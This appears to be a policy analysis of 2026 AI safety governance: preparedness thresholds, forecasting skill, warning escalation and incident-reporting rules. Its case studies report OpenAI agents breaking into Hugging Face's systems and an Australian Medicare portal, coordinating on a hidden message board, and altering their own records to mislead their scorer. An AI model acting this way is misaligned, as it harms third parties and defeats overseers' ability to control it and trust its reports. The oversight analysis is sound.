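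Safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's staff also judge what is sufficient. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework was not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards will work. Two executives could both follow the framework faithfully even if one accepted a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail and the other accepted only a 0.1% chance.

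### Acting on what OpenAI could not rule out

The framework had its first serious test at the Critical level in August 2026. OpenAI ran internal tests for a few days, consulted experts and concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and tightened security before finishing its evaluation.

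OpenAI used its discretion to be cautious here. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached it. OpenAI was also committed to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. It went further than that without halting completely. It would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, and pause the work that did not meet the stricter controls.

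The formal decision came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company learned in between. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI then designated it Critical.

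If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before tightening security, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls. The early decision looks right, but a single case can't show whether OpenAI has good judgement or was cautious at the right moment. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Without a number, nobody can later check whether OpenAI's staff were well informed, or whether they would have acted at 2%.

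OpenAI made a separate judgement when it decided that Astra was safe enough to release. When it tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for other safeguards to catch, such as programs that monitor conversations. OpenAI believed that the safeguards together were sufficient, but an outsider cannot tell from the refusal rate alone whether it was right.

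### A weapons threshold that depends on one word

Anthropic faced a similar decision in June 2026 over its CB-2 threshold, which covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5, the company accepted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

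The two statements are compatible. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. With the model's help, a well-funded team would have to be able to design and use a weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that doubles such a specialist's speed gives significant help but does not substitute for the specialist.

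It is much harder to say when help becomes substitution. A model might cover nine of the ten things a team needs from the specialist, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the tenth is a serious obstacle. Anthropic also revised the definition on 26 May, two weeks before it published the assessment, to match the threat more closely. That may have been an improvement, since a badly worded threshold leads to bad answers. But when a company revises a threshold so soon before an assessment, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it did so to fix a mistake or because the change suited the company.

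### Why Anthropic gave up some of its triggers

Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied heavily on fixed thresholds as triggers. Explaining its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that these thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models clearly came close to a threshold, but the tests could not show whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, the company has a more powerful model, so the results apply to an older one. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty, but found that the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments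 and competitors to act.

Some triggers had gone out of date earlier. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule that testers should use 1% of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities, along with a fixed sixfold safety buffer. It has also repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. It admitted that the threshold had been hard to put into practice.

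The new policy relies less on lists of required controls. For the most serious risks, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet all the recommendations by itself, and it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they also argued that if declaring a threshold crossed would force a company to stop, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model falls just short, so the old policy could have distorted the measurement it depended on. They first reacted badly to the rewrite but came to view it more favourably, partly because Anthropic now has to publish regular reports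 on its overall level of risk. They still objected that the company largely assesses its own work.

### What each approach is good for

The case for fixed triggers is that people set them before they have a launch to protect. Outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did, and a junior employee can point to a written rule instead of having to win an argument with an executive. Triggers can also get companies to do expensive work. Anthropic says its early policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

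Discretion lets people use evidence that nobody anticipated. If a rule had relied on METR's usual score, GPT-5.6 Sol would have counted as an 11-hour model, and the cheating would have been treated as a minor detail. Discretion also allows a proportionate response, whereas people will be reluctant to use a trigger that can only stop everything. The weakness of discretion is that a decision-maker who wants to go ahead can usually find a respectable reason, and nobody can prove that they broke a rule.

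A company can combine the two by setting a rule for what happens when the evidence remains unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for training and testing its more capable models. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

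Staff still use their judgement, but doubt now leads to a pause. This procedure applies the low threshold from the calculation above without anyone having to agree on a value for p during an emergency. However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and false alarms will interrupt useful work. Tired staff might also dismiss alarms too readily, so the company would need to check a sample of the ones they cleared.

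### How to score a forecast

The decision rule needs a probability, so good judgement includes estimating probabilities well. Researchers have measured this skill for decades. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The *Brier score* measures overall accuracy. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

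Suppose four officials assess ten models, and two of the models later turn out to have a serious flaw:

| Official's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 70% for the two flawed models, 10% for the rest | 0.026 |
| 20% for every model | 0.16 |
| 0% for every model | 0.20 |
| 50% for every model | 0.25 |

The official who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a flawed model from a sound one. The official in the first row is far more useful, because those forecasts show which models to investigate.

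An official who never sees any danger scores almost as well as one with perfect calibration, and the gap shrinks as events become rarer. If one model in a hundred causes a disaster, always saying 0% scores 0.01 and always saying 1% scores 0.0099. That difference is tiny, even though the decision rule set the threshold between releasing and delaying a model at about 1%. At the 45 major releases a year assumed in the earlier staffing calculation, a disaster would occur about once every two years, so it would take decades to learn which official was better.

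Employers would have to score forecasts of more frequent events instead. An evaluator could estimate the chance that a repeated test will exceed the company's limit, or that outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month. These forecasts can be checked within weeks. Someone who is consistently wrong about them is unlikely to be reliable on rarer dangers, though being right is weaker evidence that someone will be reliable on those dangers.

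### What an hour of training achieved

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that took part in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average different estimates and watch for common biases.

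Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that the course, which took less than an hour, improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with the untrained group, and that the benefit appeared in all four years. Someone who would otherwise have scored 0.20 would score about 0.18 or 0.19. People in the project also forecast better in teams, and putting the top 2% together in elite teams improved their accuracy further.

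Random assignment makes this strong evidence that training works, at least for questions with a clear answer within about a year. An AI regulator could adopt the course almost unchanged, and should, since it takes only an hour per person. But the gain is modest, and a forecast about a company's release decision, unlike a tournament forecast, can affect the result. If the company delays a dangerous model and fixes it, the harm never occurs, and the forecaster who warned about it may look wrong.

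### Experts who were wrong in the same direction

Forecasting AI has been harder. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and AI experts how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters' median was 2.3% and the experts' was 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. On this one question, the superforecasters' median has a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

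One bad miss proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But in 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. When most forecasters err in the same direction, averaging their forecasts or hiring more people like them does not remove the error.

This evidence applies quite directly to judgements about what the next model will be able to do. If an official puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 0.5%, the estimate is below the 1% threshold, but if such estimates have tended to be three times too low, 1.5% is the better figure. The evidence applies less well to estimates of harm. A model can beat every forecast on a mathematics test without anyone using it to hurt people, and an official who automatically tripled every estimate of risk would raise many false alarms.

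### Supervisors who waited for more evidence

An organisation can see a danger coming and still act too late. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The following month the Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. In it, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also found serious faults in its own work.

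In 2020, 2021 and 2022, the bank's supervisors noticed weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates, but they did not issue a formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but it failed before they did. By then it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before drawing a conclusion. The reviewers found that supervisors had tended to gather more evidence when they should have acted.

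The supervisors seem to have applied a standard of proof suited to punishing a bank when they were deciding whether to prevent a failure. An earlier formal finding would have done little harm, even if the bank had turned out to be sound. Better forecasting skills might have helped them see how quickly depositors could withdraw their money, but would not have lowered the standard of proof.

The review was written with hindsight, and many banks with open findings never fail. Barr also attributed part of the problem to the policies of his predecessor, Randal Quarles, who rejected the criticism. The case is useful for AI oversight mainly because the supervisors had legal powers, regular access and good figures. Banks can calculate what higher interest rates will do to their bonds. Officials assessing a result like METR's have much less evidence, so if they also wait for conclusive evidence, they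 will probably wait longer.

### Testing the choice as well as the forecast

An employer testing judgement therefore has to examine both the candidate's estimate and how they use it. METR's result would make a good exercise. Candidates could receive the three readings, the examples of cheating and OpenAI's definition of automated AI research, but not METR's conclusion. They would estimate the probability that the model meets the definition, recommend whether to proceed, and say what evidence would change their minds.

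Assessors can check part of the answer immediately. If a candidate estimates a 5% chance of a $5 billion loss and puts the cost of delay at $50 million, but still recommends going ahead, they have to explain why the rule doesn't apply. They may have a good reason, such as a cheap test that would settle the question or a delay that would prevent almost none of the harm. Assessors could score those reasons independently, without knowing the candidates' backgrounds. If the assessors' scores differ widely, the employer does not yet have a reliable test of judgement.

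The forecasts take longer to check, and employers would have to keep them after hiring. A candidate's short-term predictions would build up into a record within a year, but employers would still have to judge choices about rare disasters by whether the reasoning seemed sound to people who may share the candidate's blind spots.

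## Do warnings reach someone with the power to act?

Good judgement cannot prevent harm if the warning stops at someone who cannot act on it. Two incidents in 2026 have unusually full records of how warnings were passed on. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its health portals three months earlier. In both cases, people inside OpenAI had important information weeks before it reached others who needed it.

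### The parts of an escalation route

A working escalation route has six parts:

| Part | What it settles | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which events staff must report | People wait until they are sure |
| Named recipient | Who has to respond | The warning sits in a shared inbox |
| Deadline | How long each step may take | Checking the facts goes on for weeks |
| Way round a blocked manager | Where to go if the first recipient does nothing | One person can bury a concern |
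| Protection for the reporter | Whether speaking up can cost someone their job | Staff keep quiet or resign |
| Stop authority | Who can halt the work | Everyone knows about the danger and the work continues |

The number of steps also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each manager passes on a genuine warning four times out of five. If it has to get through four managers, the chance that it reaches the top is:

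0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

With only two managers in the way, the chance is 64%. If the company keeps all four but adds a second route that works half the time, the chance that at least one route succeeds is:

1 − (0.59 × 0.5) ≈ 70%

This assumes that the two routes fail independently, which is optimistic. If nobody in the company understands the danger, both will fail.

A route that passes every warning upward can overwhelm the person who receives them. Suppose a monitoring system raises 1,000 alerts a year and ten of them are serious. A chief executive who received them all would soon stop reading them. If a first reviewer passes on nine of the ten serious alerts and one in twenty of the others, the executive receives about 59, a manageable number, and 15% of those are serious. But the reviewer has also dismissed one serious alert, and nobody will know unless someone else checks the dismissed alerts.

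### Inside the company, to a regulator and to the public

Raising a warning inside a company is the fastest way to escalate it, and usually the only way to stop a test while it is running. It fails when the company's leaders don't understand the warning or don't want to hear it.

A regulator has no product launch to protect and may be able to fine the company or restrict a model. But it usually hears about problems later, and it can act only within its legal powers. Telling the public requires no cooperation from the company or the regulator, and it also warns people who might be harmed, but it is the hardest step to reverse. A premature announcement can reveal a security flaw before anyone has fixed it, or falsely accuse a company.

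Warnings can also come from outside the company. The European Commission's Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires AI companies that sign it to give third parties a secure way to report security problems. When a model enters another company's systems, that company may notice before the model's developer does, as Hugging Face did.

### What companies must report, and how fast

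Three sets of rules give developers of the most capable models a deadline for reporting incidents:

| Rules | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents involving the model | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
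| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

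The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives the two-day and five-day limits. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), after the first report the company must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

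A company may not know much after two days, so the Code lets it send an incomplete first report. The company therefore can't justify missing the deadline by saying that it is still investigating. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the company must record which information is missing, and that the amount of detail should match the severity of the incident. Later reports can add any failures of the company's safeguards and any pattern of near misses connected to the incident.

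The Code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. This is fair to a company that could not have known, but it also means that the deadlines may never start for a company with poor monitoring.

SB 53 covers fewer incidents than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. Most kinds involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face incident qualifies. Nobody was hurt, but some agents altered parts of their own records to mislead the program they thought would score them. The Australian incident would be even harder to fit into the definition.

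None of the three requires the developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered. Other laws might, especially if the model took personal data, but a developer could report to the authorities in Brussels or Sacramento on time without telling the victim.

### Protection for people who report

These deadlines bind companies. An employee who thinks their company is hiding an incident needs a different way to report it and some protection against losing their job.

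SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and brief directors and officers every quarter, leaving out any whom the report accuses. That briefing is a way round a blocked manager. But an engineer in a product team may not count as a protected employee, and the list of recipients does not include journalists or foreign regulators. (Broader employment law may still help them.)

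The EU's AI Office opened a Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. It lets people send encrypted reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish, and exchange messages with officials afterwards. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and normally requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. It protects people who go public mainly if they already reported the problem and nobody acted, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger.

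The directive may be of little use to an employee in San Francisco, who could send a report to Brussels but would probably struggle to enforce EU protection against an employer in California. Most of the people who see the most capable models first therefore depend mainly on American law and their employer's policies. The Future of Life Institute lists whistleblower protection among the Code's requirements for signatories.

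Three months is also far too long to wait when an incident unfolds over a weekend. Whistleblower channels are most useful for lasting problems, such as a company repeatedly misreporting its test results.

### Hugging Face: who knew and who decided

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. The best account of who knew what is in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

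| Date in 2026 | Who knew or was told | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not | OpenAI was still reviewing its handling of early signals in August |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; responders trace the activity to a cyber evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
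| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | They take the service offline and fix the flaws they know about |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion at about this time | It removes the attacker and calls in outside specialists |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public and law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible | – |
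| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | It asks whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A third alert reaches OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the evaluation the same day |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the attack and tells Hugging Face | It blocks the evaluation completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | – |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

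In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said that an AI system had carried out the attack but could not say which one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its models' involvement five days later. OpenAI had asked Hugging Face about the attack on 17 July, but did not realise for another three days that its own models had carried it out.

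The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders had identified the evaluation behind the activity and knew about the message board, but they seem to have misjudged what the activity meant. Stopping an internal test causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so even a small chance of serious harm would have justified it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

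OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet an internal team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had linked it to the evaluation only eight days before the outage. The knowledge failed to pass from researchers to security staff, and also from one group of incident responders to the people leading the next response.

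If the team in May told nobody, it needed a rule specifying when it had to report. If it told a manager who let the matter drop, it needed a second way to escalate. In either case, a shared record of unusual model behaviour would have helped the leaders in July, provided they had to check it before restarting the evaluations.

### Why the third alert worked

OpenAI received the third alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Its responders did this before they knew of any connection with Hugging Face, so someone had the authority to stop the test, at least by then. On-call staff gave advice on 27 June, but it is less clear who had the authority to make the decision that day.

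The third alert concerned unusual use of credentials for the same internal service that agents had taken control of two weeks earlier. That is easier to recognise as an emergency than agents leaving each other messages. The news from Hugging Face may also have made staff more alert, although OpenAI did not see a link at first.

A shortage of staff could have played a part, because all three alerts came at a weekend, when the researchers who might have explained the agents' behaviour were less likely to be at work. But OpenAI acted within hours of the third alert, which came on a Sunday, so weekend staffing does not explain the whole difference. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its arrangements so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

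Clearer roles and better judgement would probably have made the most difference. If a rule had required on-call staff to stop any test in which agents escaped their limits, nobody would have had to recognise the full danger on 27 June. More people answering alerts under the old rules might have reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's planned changes mostly fit this explanation. It promised to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, name the teams that must join a response, and clarify who may pause work, notify those affected or approve a restart. Those changes cover the trigger, the recipient and the authority to stop work. OpenAI later added a deadline by adopting a 30-minute rule for security alarms. The plan does little for an employee whose manager dismisses a concern, but there is no public evidence that a manager suppressed one here.

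### How much of this outsiders have checked

Nearly all the information about OpenAI's staff in the timeline comes from OpenAI. The company is frank about several failures in its report, and Platformer noted that it had no obligation to publish so much detail. But OpenAI was describing its own decisions while state officials were beginning to investigate. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week, and others had asked it to preserve documents.

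Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the models did and why for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, and they did not see the company's report before publication.

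OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from redactions described in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that they knew while writing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They stood by their findings, but a regulator with a right of entry would not have to consider whether it would be invited back.

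METR had asked for more in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it wanted companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, with the right to interview staff. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Interviews are the obvious way to find out what the team did with its May observation and why the on-call staff advised against stopping the test.

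### The Medicare portal: 92 days to reach the prime minister's office

The Australian incident was less serious, but its record has the advantage of including the government's own emails. Ministers released almost 100 pages of them on 23 November after a senator requested them, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the events. The dates below are Australian, so some are a day later than in American accounts.

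| Date in 2026 | Who knew or was told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody, as far as the record shows | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gains unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | It records the incident during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
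| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | Technology executives at the agency | The security chief tells them of a potential vulnerability |
| 15 September | The agency's cybersecurity team | It confirms that the vulnerability is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials | The news reaches them nine days after OpenAI's email |
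| 24 September | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. But the flaw stayed open while nobody in Canberra knew about it, and a criminal could have used it too.

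It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office, and each part of the delay had a different cause:

| Delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's discovery | 54 days | Checking test runs as they happen |
| From discovery to the email | 29 days | A deadline and someone responsible for telling the victim |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A named contact and a rule for passing incidents upward |

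More staff might have helped most with the first delay. OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. No team could read that many, so OpenAI would have needed better software as well as more reviewers. The government also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government would investigate why.

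A deadline would have done the most to shorten the second delay. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report would have wasted the agency's time. But OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August and the details later. A five-day limit like the Code's would have required the first report by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email.

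That is only a comparison, because the Code does not require reports to Australia and officials might not have considered the breach serious enough to count. The same deadline would have changed nothing at Hugging Face, because the delay came before it would have started. OpenAI told the company and the public within about a day of realising that its models were involved.

Albanese objected to how OpenAI had notified the government as well as to the delay. The company chose a poor recipient, reporting what may have been the first AI attack on a government website to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. The mailbox was a proper address for reporting a software flaw, and the email described the problem as a "security vulnerability", but an official who reads that phrase will think first about fixing the server. The warning might have reached ministers sooner if OpenAI had written in the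 subject line that its model had broken into a government system.

The agency did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and it began to check the claim only after the weekend. Extra weekend staff might have saved two or three days. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw the day after it started checking, but telling the rest of the government took longer. The documents show that staff in Canberra worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

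OpenAI had the authority to warn the government at any time, and the agency could have warned the prime minister's office, but no rule required anyone to do so by a certain time.

The government set up a taskforce to review its procedures and consider whether anyone had broken the law. The affair has strengthened the case for AI safety legislation, which the government may introduce in 2027. If the law includes a reporting deadline, it should name the office that receives reports, because otherwise a company could meet the deadline by reporting to the wrong office.

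### When a concern stopped the work

OpenAI did act on warnings later in the year. After the Hugging Face attack, it delayed training runs for its most advanced models, and in August it slowed work on Astra. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after disclosing that agents had probed American government websites.

In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. The warning reached a person or group with the authority to stop the release while the model was still unavailable to the public, and they accepted a delay.

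The decision depended on staff who could design and interpret the tests, which gives some support to the case for more evaluators. But OpenAI also had evaluators in June. By September, its executives had spent two months dealing with the consequences of ignoring an early signal, and investigators and foreign governments were watching them. Any manager would have found it easier to get the executives' attention then than in June.

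The decision therefore shows that OpenAI can stop a release, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary employee's warning would reach the company's leaders in a quieter year. A company could test this by giving an evaluator a realistic but invented result on a Saturday, without telling the managers, and timing how long the result takes to reach someone who can stop the work.
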